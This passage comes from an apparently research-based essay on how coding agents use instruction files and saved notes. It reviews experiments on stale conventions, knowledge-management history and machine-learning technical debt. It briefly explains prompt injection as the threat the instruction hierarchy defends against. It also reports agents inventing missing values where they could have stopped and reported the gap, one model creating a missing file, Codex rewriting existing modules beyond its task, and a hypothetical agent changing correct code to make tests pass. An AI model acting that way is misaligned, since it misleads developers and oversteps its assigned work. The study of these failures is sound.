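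Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had found the same tendency earlier in the year, in a harsher test reported in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They wrote ten engineering rules into a file called STYLE.md and supplied existing code that broke four or all ten of them. They then gave the agent small programming tasks one at a time, so that it could not read ahead and write everything from one template. In all 39 trials, which covered three models in one agent program and a second program for comparison, the agent followed the written rule in every decision where it conflicted with the existing code.

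The agents might have followed the file only because its rules were sensible, so Mohammadi and colleagues swapped the two sides in some of the trials, putting the worse practice in the file and the better one in the code. The agents still followed the file. They calculated money in floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors, although the code around them used whole cents.

Another comparison measured how much worse the agent did with a wrong standard than with none, by counting how often it chose the better form in 3,385 decisions across 30 trials.

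| What the agent had | Decisions written in the better form |
|---|---|
| A correct written standard | 100% |
| No standard, only existing code in the better form | 33% |
| A stale standard demanding the worse form | 0% |

A stale standard was worse than none, so the researchers conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. But their file was wrong on every contested point. A real instruction file is mostly right, so the result supports deleting only its stale lines.

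The 33% result also suggests that deleting entries is risky, because good code in the same project guided only a third of the agents' choices even with no rule to contradict it. In other trials, Mohammadi and colleagues removed every value that a task depended on, so that the only correct response was to stop and report the problem. Claude Opus did so in 8 of 8 trials, Sonnet in 2 of 8, and GPT-5 in Codex CLI in none of 8, inventing values instead. Haiku created the missing file itself in 3 of 8 trials. Deleting a wrong entry is safe when the agent can find the answer elsewhere in the project, but if the answer was written down only in that entry, many agents will guess.

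### Why the file prevails over the code

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a message attributed to the user, right after the system prompt (the agent maker's own instructions to the model). Anthropic's documentation calls the file's contents "context", but the message introduces them with "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written." The project's code arrives later, as the output of a file-reading tool.

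Developers train models to rank these routes. Under the instruction hierarchy, a model should obey system and user messages ahead of any text that a tool returns. This is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a web page or file so that an agent will carry them out. OpenAI's published rules for its models give tool output no authority of its own. The training makes it harder for an attacker to take over an agent through a code comment, but it also means that an outdated line in AGENTS.md outranks the code it once described.

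This explanation led Xu and Wu to predict that agents would follow the file even after recognizing the conflict, and that an instruction giving the code precedence would reverse the outcome. In their second condition, they tested the latter prediction by adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which both agents load alongside the project's own. The sentence directs the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply.

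The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% overall. Codex, which had matched it in only 0.8% of its choices, now did so in 88.3%, while Claude Code's share went up from 7.5% to 94.4%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and its test pass rate rose from 78.8% to 100%. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs with the sentence. Claude Code's emphatic introduction cannot be the main reason the agents originally followed the file, since Codex adds no such text and followed the file even more often.

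Both predictions came true, but they would also have come true if models simply obeyed the most explicit command, however it reached them. The experiment did not vary how the rule was delivered. A direct test would deliver the same stale rule once through the instruction file and once as tool output.

The STYLE.md trials come close to such a test, and their results only partly fit the ranking account. Neither Claude Code nor Codex loads a file of that name automatically. The tasks told the agent to reread it, so the rules probably reached the model as tool output, just like the code, yet the agents followed them every time. The instruction to read the file may have given it the authority of the user's message, or rules in prose may carry more weight than examples in code. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading explains this. This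 matters for a knowledge store because agents read skills and notes on demand through tools. If only the route to the model mattered, a stale skill would do less damage than a stale line in CLAUDE.md, but the STYLE.md result suggests that a team should not count on that.

### How people read outdated documents

Engineers have long used documents they know are wrong. *How Software Engineers Use Documentation* (Lethbridge, Singer and Forward, 2003) combined interviews at 13 organizations, observation at a telecommunications company and a survey with 48 respondents. Of the 45 who answered the relevant questions, 68% agreed that documentation is always outdated relative to the system, but 81% agreed that it can be useful even when it is not up to date.

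They could hold both views because they did not trust all documents equally. The interviewed engineers were more likely to trust a description of the overall architecture, or of a feature's purpose, than an account of the details. The survey responses followed a similar pattern. The correlation between a document's perceived accuracy and how often people used it was 0.67 for test plans and similar material, 0.58 for low-level design documents, 0.41 for architecture documents, and almost zero for specifications. Lethbridge and colleagues conclude that the closer a document is to the code, the more accurate it must be before engineers will use it. However, the numbers come from a small group of volunteers, and frequent use may also improve accuracy, since people may take better care of the documents they use most.

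Agents show little of this caution. In the experiment on stale paths, they acted most uniformly on the test command, which is the sort of detail engineers expect to be out of date. Engineers also read documentation less often than agents do. At the telecommunications company, they consulted it in 12 of 357 logged events, about 3%, and an engineer who has stopped trusting a document can stop opening it. An agent receives its instruction file at the start of every session, even if the file was wrong in the last one.

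Accurate documents can also hurt their readers' performance. Haas and Hansen (2005), in *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance*, studied 182 sales proposals at a management consulting company where teams could use stored documents and advice from colleagues. Highly experienced teams were more likely than inexperienced ones to lose a bid when they used these sources. Teams that needed to stand out from strong competitors were also less likely to win if they used stored documents. In other situations, using them helped.

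Their explanation is that searching the database, reading the results and adapting them to the client leaves a team less time for the proposal itself, and that an experienced team has little to learn in return. The teams chose when to consult the database, so some may have turned to it because a bid was already going badly.

An agent doesn't have to search for an instruction file that loads automatically, so this part of the explanation does not apply to it. The other part, that stored text is most useful to a reader who lacks the knowledge, applies at least loosely. When a bug report already contained the function's name, Haiku mostly ignored the old folder in aghub's instructions. When the report was vague, the stale line was the agent's only starting point, and the agent followed it every time. A wrong entry therefore misleads an agent most easily on the tasks where it most needs its store.

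Agents can also pass outdated text on to people. In March 2026 Amazon said that one of several recent outages of its shopping site involved an engineer following "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It called the cause a user error that its systems had allowed to have a broader impact than it should have, and said that none of the outages involved AI-written code. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (*Fortune*, 2026) contrasts this statement with a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference had disappeared before the meeting to discuss them.

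Accounts conflict on how much AI contributed to the outages overall, but the detail about the wiki comes from Amazon itself. Amazon did not identify the outage or describe the wiki page, so the six-hour checkout failure that Roytburg describes from the same period may have had another cause.

In the incident, unlike in the experiments, a person stood between the outdated page and the system. An engineer who opens an old wiki page can see its age and neglected links and may discount its contents, but one who receives only the tool's conclusion may never see the page. Having a human approve an agent's suggestion is therefore weak protection against stale text unless the agent also shows its source and the source's date.

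### When the entry is ahead of the code

The sentence that Xu and Wu tested relies on their experiment's assumption that the file is outdated whenever it disagrees with the code. They acknowledge this limit. In many projects the code is outdated instead, because a team writes down a new standard before updating the old code to meet it.

In the project that is removing the MUI component library, an agent told to follow the existing code would find the 74 remaining MUI imports and add another. Suppose one session in ten builds a new part of the interface, each part needs one import, and the agent follows the existing code 91% of the time. At 50 sessions a day, it would add about 137 MUI imports a month. The team removed 58 over the whole of Ghimire and Damian's study.

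Nobody has run this case with the sentence about precedence in place. The first set of STYLE.md trials tested the opposite case, where the written rules were good and the code was behind. Without any such sentence, the agents followed the rules every time and wrote better code than they found. A migration depends on agents following the written rules over the existing code, but the same behavior makes a stale rule harmful. A sentence strong enough to stop agents from following stale rules will probably also stop them from following the good rules a migration needs.

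Which default does less harm depends on how often each kind of conflict occurs. The choice hardly matters for paths, since an agent can't follow a path that doesn't exist. For rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the assumption behind the sentence looks wrong, because most of the broken rules that Ghimire and Damian found had been broken since they were written. For style conventions like `print` and `logging`, nobody seems to have counted how often the file is out of date and how often it describes a convention the code hasn't adopted yet.

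Xu and Wu suggest that makers of agent software put the rule into their own system prompts, so that it benefits every user, including those who have never heard of the problem. But the rule would also reach every project in the middle of a migration, where agents would keep returning to the old library and developers might not know why. A team can judge whether its own file tends to be behind its code or ahead of it, but a maker of agent software cannot judge that for all its customers.

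The second half of the sentence, the instruction to report inconsistencies, does no such damage, but it does take up people's attention. If every session that touches the MUI code ends with a notice about the same 74 imports, people will soon skip the notices, including the one about a stale entry.

### Entries that describe and entries that command

The difficulty is that entries that look alike can serve different purposes. As Xu and Wu point out, "Use print() for progress messages" has the form of a command, but its author was recording how the code looked at the time. When the code changes, the description becomes false, but the entry still reads as a command. "Run the tests before you commit" really is a command, and no change to the code could make it false. A rule against MUI imports is a command about future code, and the present code does not follow it.

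An entry is a description if the team would correct it on noticing that it doesn't match the code, and a command if the team would correct the code instead.

| Entry | Example | What the agent should do when the code differs |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a fact | The tests are in `tests/ifds` | Follow the system and propose a correction |
| Description in the form of a command | Use `print`, in a project that has moved to `logging` | Follow the code and report the conflict |
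| Command about new code | No new MUI imports while the team removes the library | Follow the entry in new code and leave the old code alone |
| Command about conduct | Run the tests before every commit | Follow the entry, since the code can't contradict it |

The advice to leave old code alone matters because Codex rewrote existing modules in 20 runs. Even when a rule is right and the code doesn't follow it yet, few teams want an agent to convert nine files while adding a small feature.

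Whoever writes an entry can say in a few words whether the agent should follow it. Ghimire and Damian advise recording the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. With those added, the MUI rule might read: "We are removing MUI. Existing imports remain for now. Do not add new ones, and do not convert old ones unless asked." An agent that reads this can tell that the 74 counterexamples are temporary exceptions. A description can also include its status, as in "As of May, modules report progress with `print`; if the code differs, follow the code." The general sentence could then apply only to entries without such wording. That combination is untested, and the longer wording takes up space in every session.

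For the many entries without such a mark, the project's history can suggest what the entry was meant to be. If the code matched the entry when it was written but differs now, the entry is probably a description that went stale. If the code already differed then, the entry was probably a goal or a mistake. An agent with access to Git can check this in a few calls, using the same search an auditor would use. Checking in every session would be as wasteful as the stale test command was, so it makes sense only when the agent has found a conflict that affects its task.

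A repository's history cannot show whether a team still intends to enforce a rule it wrote. In Ghimire and Damian's study, the code broke the ban on a standard Go package as often at the end as at the start. That record would look the same whether the team still meant to enforce the ban or had forgotten it, so an agent that finds such a rule has to ask somebody.

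## Deciding what to let into the store

If the code has broken a rule ever since the rule was written, an agent can find out what the team meant only by asking. The team could have recorded its intention when it wrote the rule, and decided then whether the rule belonged in the store. An entry left out of the store can't go stale, but its absence can also be a problem. In the discussions that Aghajani and colleagues classified, more than half of the complaints about documentation content concerned missing information.

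### Large or selective

Companies faced this choice when they began to build databases of reports, proposals and advice for their own staff. Storage is cheap and nobody can predict which document a colleague will need, which favors a large database. But the colleague has to find that document among all the others and work out whether it applies. Hansen and Haas, who later ran the study of sales proposals described above, made this point in a 2001 paper on how a management consulting company circulated electronic documents. They observed that people have too little attention for all the information available. Garud and Kumaraswamy (2005), in *Vicious and Virtuous Circles in the Management of Knowledge*, found the same at Infosys, an Indian company that writes software for clients around the world.

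Infosys had encouraged employees to write up their experience since 1992, at first on paper and later on an internal website. Around 2000 it launched KShop, a central portal for case studies, project proposals and reusable code. Few people used it. Employees still asked colleagues for help, and project teams kept their own collections. So in early 2001 the company's knowledge management group began rewarding contributions. Employees earned points for submitting or reviewing an item and could exchange them for money or prizes. A public scoreboard showed their totals.

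Within a year, Infosys employees had contributed more than 2,400 items to the portal, and nearly a fifth of the staff had contributed at least one. The volunteer reviewers could not keep up, and items of uncertain quality began to appear. Some questionable items received high ratings from colleagues, and one manager told the researchers that people were gaming the system. A member of the knowledge management group described how someone might spend two or three days on three documents from the portal, find none of them useful, and start to doubt that searching was worth the trouble. That was a lot of time to lose, since many Infosys projects lasted only six weeks to three months. Some employees said it was quicker to do the work from scratch or ask somebody they knew.

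In April 2002 the group changed the rules so that the score depended partly on ratings from people who had used an item, and anyone who gave a high rating had to show proof of the benefit. The group also cut the points for reviewing and made it harder to turn points into money. One volunteer in each project team became responsible for making sure the team wrote up what it had learned. Over the next two quarters the number of new contributors per quarter fell by nearly 37% and the number of new items by about 26%. Contributions then levelled off and rose again more slowly. Users reported that they spent less time searching and that the items were better.

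Garud and Kumaraswamy based this account on 56 interviews over three years, company documents, and a colleague's 45 days inside the firm. These sources are good evidence of how the overload came about, but weaker evidence about the remedy, because Infosys made several changes at once, there was no comparison group, and the evidence of improvement comes from users' reports. Infosys had also reviewed and cleared an earlier case study that the researchers wrote from the same work.

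The case supports checking new items more than keeping a store small. Garud and Kumaraswamy mention no removal of old items, and new ones kept arriving, so KShop was presumably larger when users were satisfied than when they complained. Haas and Hansen similarly concluded from the sales teams they studied that performance depends on how a firm uses its knowledge, not on how much it has.

Even without prizes, an agent told to save a lesson at the end of every session will write one every time, whether or not there was anything to learn. Garud and Kumaraswamy describe something close to this at Infosys, where the rewards led some employees to write down "more than they knew". The shortage of reviewers would carry over as well. In the invented repository, 50 sessions a day would produce 50 notes, and a person who took five minutes to check each one would need more than four hours a day. If only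 one session in ten produced a note, the checking would take 25 minutes.

Infosys could at least tell that something was wrong, because employees complained and went back to asking colleagues, but agents that load an instruction file in every session give no such warning.

### Notes written for oneself

How much an entry has to contain depends on who will read it. *Toward a Theory of Knowledge Reuse* (Markus, 2001) distinguishes four situations by who reuses the knowledge and for what purpose. Each has a rough counterpart in an agent's store.

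| Who reuses the knowledge | Counterpart in a knowledge store |
|---|---|
| People who produced it themselves | An agent reads a note from its own earlier session |
| People who reuse each other's contributions | A reviewing agent reads a note that a coding agent saved |
| Novices looking for expertise | An agent reads an instruction file by an experienced developer |
| People who search records made for other purposes | An agent combs old session logs for lessons |

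A writer who expects to be the only reader can leave out nearly everything. A developer who has spent the morning finding out why the tests could not reach their database will understand the note "5433, not 5432", but a colleague would not know that the numbers are network ports, let alone which program they concern. According to Helpjuice's *Act*, a second-hand summary on a software vendor's site, 2002 work by Fruchter and Demian found that reusing other people's knowledge fails much more often than reusing one's own, partly because the context has been lost.

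*Knowledge Re-Use Situations in an Enterprise Systems Context*, a qualitative study of a company that provides business software as a service, supported Markus's four types and proposed a fifth. It started from a similar failure, in which organizations captured little usable knowledge while installing their business software and then lacked that knowledge when the first major upgrade came.

An agent that saves a note for later doesn't belong in the first row of the table, even though the same program writes and reads the note, because it returns without any memory of the session in which it wrote it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* calls an agent "a newcomer at the start of every session". The agent is in the same position as the developer with the port numbers when it writes the note, but it is in the colleague's position when it reads it.

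It isn't quite a novice either. The agent that reads the note knows as much about databases in general as the agent that wrote it, so a note need not explain what a port is. Only the episode is missing: what the agent saw, under what conditions, and how sure it was. Compare two versions of the same note:

- "The test database runs on port 5433."
- "On 3 June another program was using port 5432 on this machine, so I ran the test database on 5433."

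A developer who had written the first version would remember that the problem lasted only a day. An agent reading it in July can't know that, and the experiments with outdated conventions suggest that it will do as the note says. The second version is nearly three times as long, but it lets a later reader see that the note has probably expired. Markus was writing about people, so applying the argument to agents is an analogy. It should be tested by giving agents the same lessons with and without the circumstances in which they were learned.

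People who write instruction files know why each rule exists, but the agent does not, so the reason is the easiest thing to leave out.

### How entries get into instruction files

Most directives in the instruction files that projects write for coding agents give no reason. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked all 22,854 public GitHub repositories that had at least 1,000 stars, recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages, and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder of 26.3%. Language models split the files into 341,852 statements and labelled each one, but the main figures come from a sample of 992 repositories labelled by a stronger model. Zarzycki counted any statement with binding force as a directive, from a strict rule to a permission, and 74.0% of directives gave no reason. Most repositories (82.9%) gave a reason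 somewhere, but only 10.8% cited an incident or other evidence.

Many directives don't need a stated reason. The purpose of "Run `pnpm test`" is obvious, but the purpose of a ban on a particular library is not, and the 74% figure covers both kinds. That figure also depends on a model's judgment of what counts as a reason. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' labels. He and the models agreed on whether a statement was a description or a rule in 82% to 83% of cases, but on its subject in only 43% to 50%.

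Some entries have no recorded reason because nobody in the project chose them individually. In 15.8% of the repositories with instructions, Zarzycki found the signature of an `/init` command, which has an agent read the repository and draft the instruction file. Another 1.6% contained a block that a development tool had inserted automatically. The development server of Next.js, a website framework, adds one to warn the model that the framework may have changed since the model was trained. In 3.4%, at least one paragraph also appeared word for word in the files of two or more other owners, and 32 projects shared one set of general guidelines for coding agents. The true shares are probably higher, since many tools leave no signature.

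Copying text from another project is risky where projects want opposite things. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting the AI agent and 3.5% require it. A team that copied either rule would find nothing in its own code to show if the rule was wrong for it.

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, catalogued the entries and habits that practitioners advise against. Programmers use the word "smell" for a visible sign of a likely problem. The researchers took the first 30 results of a Google search for good and bad practice in these files, kept 14 articles, and grouped the warnings in them into six smells. They then looked for the smells in the files of 100 popular repositories.

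| Smell | What the file contains | What to ask before adding an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Style rules that an automatic checker already enforces | Does a tool enforce this already? |
| Context bloat | Too many rules, examples and minor details | Does every session need this? |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for rare or special tasks | Would it do as a skill? |
| Blind reference | A pointer to another document without saying what it is for | When should the agent open it? |
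| Init fossilization | A generated draft that nobody has revised | Has a person read this line? |
| Conflicting instructions | Rules that contradict each other | Does another entry cover this? |

Lint leakage was the most common smell, found in 62 of the 100 files, followed by context bloat in 42 and skill leakage in 35. The smells tended to occur together, which is partly expected, since instructions for rare tasks make a file longer.

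The catalogue collects advice, and the researchers did not test whether a file with a smell makes an agent work worse. Their 200-line limit for detecting bloat matches Anthropic's recommendation. The sample file on the AGENTS.md home page has rules about single quotes and semicolons, so it would have the most common smell in any project that also runs an automatic formatter. Even without such a test, there is good reason to leave these rules out of a store that has to stay accurate, because the formatter's settings decide what the code must look like and a written copy either repeats them or is wrong.

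Review seldom settles what belongs in an instruction file. Dos Santos and colleagues traced the 760 commits that changed the 100 files to 383 pull requests. People substantively discussed the instruction file in only 17 of those pull requests, and only two of the discussions concerned a problem from the catalogue. In one of the two, the proposal was to cut a file from 598 lines to 149.

Developers who use AI-assisted code editors say they change the rules they give the AI mainly to correct its errors, usually by adding a new prohibition, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*. Cai and colleagues collected 7,310 rules from projects that use these editors and surveyed 99 practitioners. Developers rated rules about architecture as highly important, but most of the collected rules dealt with workflow and formatting. The researchers also examined the code affected by 160 rule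 changes and found that it followed the rules more often afterwards.

That last result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because people add a rule when the agent has just done badly. Some improvement would probably follow an unusually bad result even if the rule had no effect. It is still disputed whether instruction files improve an agent's work at all.

If developers mostly write rules after an error, they know which error each rule should prevent. Yet only about one in ten repositories in Zarzycki's census cites an incident. The two studies cover different files, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers often don't record the error behind a rule, which is the most useful fact about it. Without that record, nobody can later judge whether the rule is still needed. The agent's mistake may have been a one-off, or a newer model may no longer make it.

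### An admission record

A team can keep this information in an admission record, a short note that accompanies an entry and has five fields:

- **Owner:** the person or team that can say what the entry means and whether it still applies.
- **Reason:** why the entry exists.
- **Failure it addresses:** what went wrong without it, with a link to the evidence.
- **Review trigger:** the event or date that should make the owner look at the entry again.
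- **Deletion condition:** the state of affairs in which the entry should go.

This is a practitioner's proposal that has had little testing. Each field addresses a problem documented in research, such as the missing owners that Shanto and colleagues found, but that doesn't show that teams would fill in the fields or that doing so would make their stores more accurate.

Suppose an agent in the invented repository runs the billing package's tests in parallel. The tests share one database and overwrite each other's data, so four fail at random, and the agent rewrites correct code to make them pass. A developer reverts the changes and adds "Never run the billing tests in parallel" to AGENTS.md. With an admission record, the line would instead read "Run the billing tests one at a time, because they all write to the same test database", and the team would store the following alongside it.

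| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Owner | The billing team |
| Reason | The tests share one database and overwrite each other's rows |
| Failure it addresses | On 12 May an agent ran them in parallel and "fixed" correct code (link to the session log) |
| Review trigger | Any change to `docker-compose.test.yml`, which sets up the database |
| Deletion condition | Each test process has its own database |

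In August the team gives each test process its own database, which makes the short version of the rule pointless. Nothing reveals this, because the rule names no path that a consistency checker could find missing, and the tests still pass when an agent runs them one at a time. If one session in five runs the tests and each run takes three minutes longer than necessary, agents waste half an hour a day until someone removes the line. A cautious developer who finds it in December will probably leave it alone, because "never" suggests that somebody had a good reason for it.

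With the record, the August change to `docker-compose.test.yml` shows that the rule needs review, and the deletion condition determines what to do with it. Someone still has to notice the change, so a small program could compare the files in each proposed change with the review triggers and list the affected entries. The trigger is also a path and can go stale like any other, so a checker that covers the instruction file should cover the records too.

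Not all of this should load in every session. At 60 words each, 200 records would come to 12,000 words, while the median repository in Zarzycki's census has 818 words of instructions. The entry should include the reason for the rule, which takes half a sentence and may help an agent recognize a case the rule was not meant for. The remaining fields can go in a separate file or in the message of the commit that adds the entry, which `git log -S` will find.

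A team gains little by recording who vouches for a path or a command, because a program can check either at any time. The record is most useful for rules like the one about the billing tests, which can lose their purpose without anything failing. For a ban on a library during a migration, a program can even check the deletion condition, for example by counting the files that still import MUI.

Asking for a record also makes it more work to add an entry. This is partly intended, because a developer who cannot name the failure a rule addresses may decide not to write the rule. When Infosys asked for proof behind high ratings and tightened its rewards, contributions fell and users reported better quality. But Infosys's KShop had gone largely unused before the company offered any rewards, and a team that asks for five fields may find that people stop writing entries or put filler in every field.

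An agent that has just hit the problem with the billing tests has the whole episode in its context and could fill in most of the record at once. The owner needs to be a person or a team, because the agent won't remember the decision in later sessions. The reason also needs checking, because the agent could make up a plausible one. Some of the agents that Mohammadi and colleagues tested invented missing values when they should have stopped and asked. A second model may not be a reliable reviewer, because it could approve the same mistake. In Zarzycki's census, the models agreed with each other about the subject of a statement much more closely than they agreed with him.

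Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and engineering practice, describes a design for saved notes that makes such checks possible. One part of the system keeps an unedited log of what happened, and another derives notes from the log, each with a reference to its origin. If a note turns out to be wrong or badly worded, the team can rewrite it from the log, which it couldn't do if an agent had overwritten the only copy. Jarmak warns that the strength of the evidence in the review varies by topic. Following this design, the failure field in the admission record should include a link to the log or failed test run that a person can open, not only the agent's summary.

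## Testing what each entry contributes: lessons from machine-learning systems

An admission record shows why a team added an entry, but not whether the entry changes what agents do. The team can test this by removing the entry and measuring how the agents' behavior changes, a method called ablation. Engineers who build machine-learning systems have long had the same question about their inputs. These systems learn from past examples to make predictions, such as whether a user will click on an advertisement. Each kind of information a system uses, such as the user's country or the time of day, is called a feature. Engineers can add a feature in an afternoon, but someone then has to maintain the data behind it for years.

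### How machine-learning systems build up debt

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience running machine-learning systems at Google to argue that these systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that come from their data, which compilers can't check. They did not measure how common each problem is. Most of the problems have a plausible counterpart in an agent's knowledge store, but there is evidence for only some of these counterparts.

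Entanglement means that no input is independent of the others. If a team adds or removes one feature, the model may give different weight to all the rest, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Editing a knowledge store does not retrain the agent's model, but one text can still affect how useful another is. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this for whole documents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. Model-generated instruction files did not help agents in ordinary repositories, but they raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average after the researchers deleted all the other documentation. Whether single entries interact in this way is an open question.

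A correction cascade starts when a team has a model for one problem, needs one for a slightly different problem, and quickly solves it by adding a small second model that adjusts the original's output. If the team stacks a third model on top, improving the original can make the final result worse, because the later models compensate for its old errors. In a knowledge store, the counterpart is an entry that corrects another entry. Suppose one line is "Run all the tests before you finish", and somebody later adds "Skip the browser tests unless you changed the interface". If a developer then shortens the original to "Run the unit tests", the exception no longer makes sense. Sculley and colleagues recommend building the correction into the original model, which for a store means rewriting the original line to cover both cases. This is only an analogy so far, but such chains are likely because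 people add to instruction files far more often than they delete from them.

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model, so any change the team makes could break it. The counterpart in a knowledge store is a reader the entry's editor doesn't know about, such as another agent that shares the same notes or a project that copied the text. Zarzycki found identical paragraphs in the files of unrelated owners, so unknown copies exist, but no one has measured the harm they do. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access so that other systems have to declare themselves before using the output. A team that maintains a shared skill could likewise keep a list of the repositories that load it.

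Unstable data dependencies are features that come from another system and can change at any time. Even correcting an error in such a feature can make the model worse, because the model has learned to compensate for it. The counterpart in a knowledge store is an entry that depends on the code it describes, and the rate at which paths go stale is direct evidence of this dependency. Entries may also depend on the model that reads them. A rule written to restrain one model's habits could make its successor too cautious, though this is conjecture.

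The usual remedy for an unstable input is to freeze a versioned copy and use it until somebody has checked the new version. Sculley and colleagues warn that a frozen copy can go stale, and freezing entries about a team's own code would make them stale as the code changes. Keeping the instruction file in the same repository already ties each version of the text to a version of the code. Freezing makes more sense for outside text, such as a skill that another team maintains, because edits to it would otherwise reach every agent unchecked.

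### Inputs that contribute little

Some features barely improve a model's predictions but can still harm them. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new numbers as features during the transition. The model goes on relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions for those products get worse. Such features get into a model in four ways, each with a counterpart in an agent's knowledge store.

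| Kind of feature | How it gets in | Counterpart in a store | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | It was useful early on, and later features made it redundant | A style rule that a formatter now enforces | dos Santos and colleagues found such rules in most files |
| Bundled | A team tests a group of features together and adds all of them | A generated draft, or a block copied from another project | Zarzycki found both; Gloaguen and colleagues found no gain from generated files |
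| Epsilon | The team accepts a tiny gain despite the added complexity | An entry that helps in one session in a thousand | Analogy only |
| Correlated | Two features vary together, and the model may credit the wrong one | An entry that repeats the README | Gloaguen and colleagues found that generated files helped only without other documentation |

Sculley and colleagues recommend finding unnecessary features by regularly leaving out each one in turn and re-evaluating the model. This test can mislead when inputs are correlated. If AGENTS.md and the README both contain the test command, removing either copy alone changes nothing. A team that then deletes both because each seemed useless loses the command, so it should delete one entry at a time and repeat the evaluation on what remains.

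### Loops, abandoned experiments and settings

A feedback loop arises when a system influences the data it later learns from. An advertising model that never shows an advertisement gets no click data that could change its estimate for that advertisement. A loop can also run through two systems, as when one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them.

A feedback loop could start in a knowledge store when an agent follows a stale entry and changes the code to match it. Codex did this in some of Xu and Wu's runs. The code then agrees with the entry, so an audit comparing the two would find nothing wrong. Later agents might take the rewritten code as confirmation of the entry, but nobody has followed the loop that far. For machine-learning systems, Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to a model's choices or keeping part of the data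 free from its influence. A team could do something similar by running a few sessions without the entry.

Developers often test an alternative inside working code by putting it behind a condition, then leave it there when the experiment ends. Sculley and colleagues illustrate the danger with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. The counterpart in an agent's knowledge store is an entry about an abandoned plan, such as the mentions of never-built folders that Ghimire and Damian found in some instruction files. A missing folder usually does little harm. Sculley and colleagues advise re-examining each experimental branch periodically, and programs can do some of the deleting.

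Configuration debt builds up in a system's settings, which include the choice of features and special cases, such as a feature that a logging error corrupted for four days. In a mature system the settings can have many more lines than the ordinary code, yet Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers often treat them as an afterthought. The parallel is close because an instruction file is a kind of configuration for an agent. Instruction files also appear to be neglected, as dos Santos and colleagues found that people seldom discuss them when reviewing changes to them.

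Sculley and colleagues want every change to settings to go through full review, and they want engineers to be able to compare versions and detect unused settings. Git already shows the differences between versions of a text file. Unused entries in an agent's instruction file are much harder to detect than unused settings. A program can list the settings that no code reads, but an agent reads every line of its instruction file, whether or not the line affects what it does.

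### A score for testing

Two years later a Google group that included Sculley turned this experience into a checklist, *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017). It lists 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with 5 points for data, 4 for model development, 6 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring scores 0.5, and more data tests would not raise it. Breck and colleagues warn that a score this low may mean serious holes in reliability.

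Several of the tests would suit a knowledge store, although nobody has published such a score for one.

| Test for a machine-learning system | Possible test for a knowledge store |
|---|---|
| Every feature is beneficial | Remove an entry or a group of entries and compare the results |
| No feature costs too much | Count the extra tokens and steps that an entry causes |
| The effect of an outdated model is known | Run today's tasks with the instruction file of six months ago |
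| The team hears about changes in the data it depends on | Notify the owner when a file named in a review trigger changes |

Breck and colleagues suggest trying models of several ages to see how quality falls with time. A team could do the same with its instruction file, and the test would be easy to set up because Git keeps every earlier version.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test had been adopted by more than 80% of them, even though the company valued testing. Several teams assumed that the larger service supplying their data would catch any problems. Breck and colleagues point out that the larger service may not check everything the smaller team needs from the data. The same could happen to a team that loads a shared skill and trusts its maintainers to test it.

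Later research has mostly asked practitioners about this debt or collected their reports, and has seldom measured how much harm it does. Bogner, Verdecchia and Gerostathopoulos (2021), in *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems*, reviewed 21 papers, 13 of them with at least one author from industry. They extracted 72 recurring bad practices and 46 proposed solutions, and identified configuration debt as one of four new types of debt in AI systems.

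Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, listed typical programming tasks in a machine-learning project and asked how each could be left out, done incompletely or done badly. This gave them 34 candidate problems, which nine practitioners discussed in two online sessions. The final list had 30 problems, and the group considered 24 of them highly relevant. Fourteen of those 24 concerned data preparation, such as handling missing values. These ratings are the opinions of practitioners from three Brazilian organizations where the researchers had contacts.

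*A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Bhatia and colleagues, who analysed places where developers had themselves admitted to debt. They also found data preparation among the parts most prone to it. Together, these studies suggest that much of the trouble lies in what goes into a model, which for an agent includes the knowledge store.

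Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, apply the debt metaphor to agents. They propose scoring categories of debt, including conflicting instructions, unversioned tools and stale memory, from 0 to 1. They illustrate the method with a simulated accounts department, so the paper offers definitions but no measurements of real systems. They also distinguish debt from the "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of keeping an unpredictable agent within acceptable bounds. This tax includes retesting after each change of model or prompt, and it continues even when there is no debt. Ablations are part of it, because their results may no longer hold once the team switches to a new model.

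### What ablation costs

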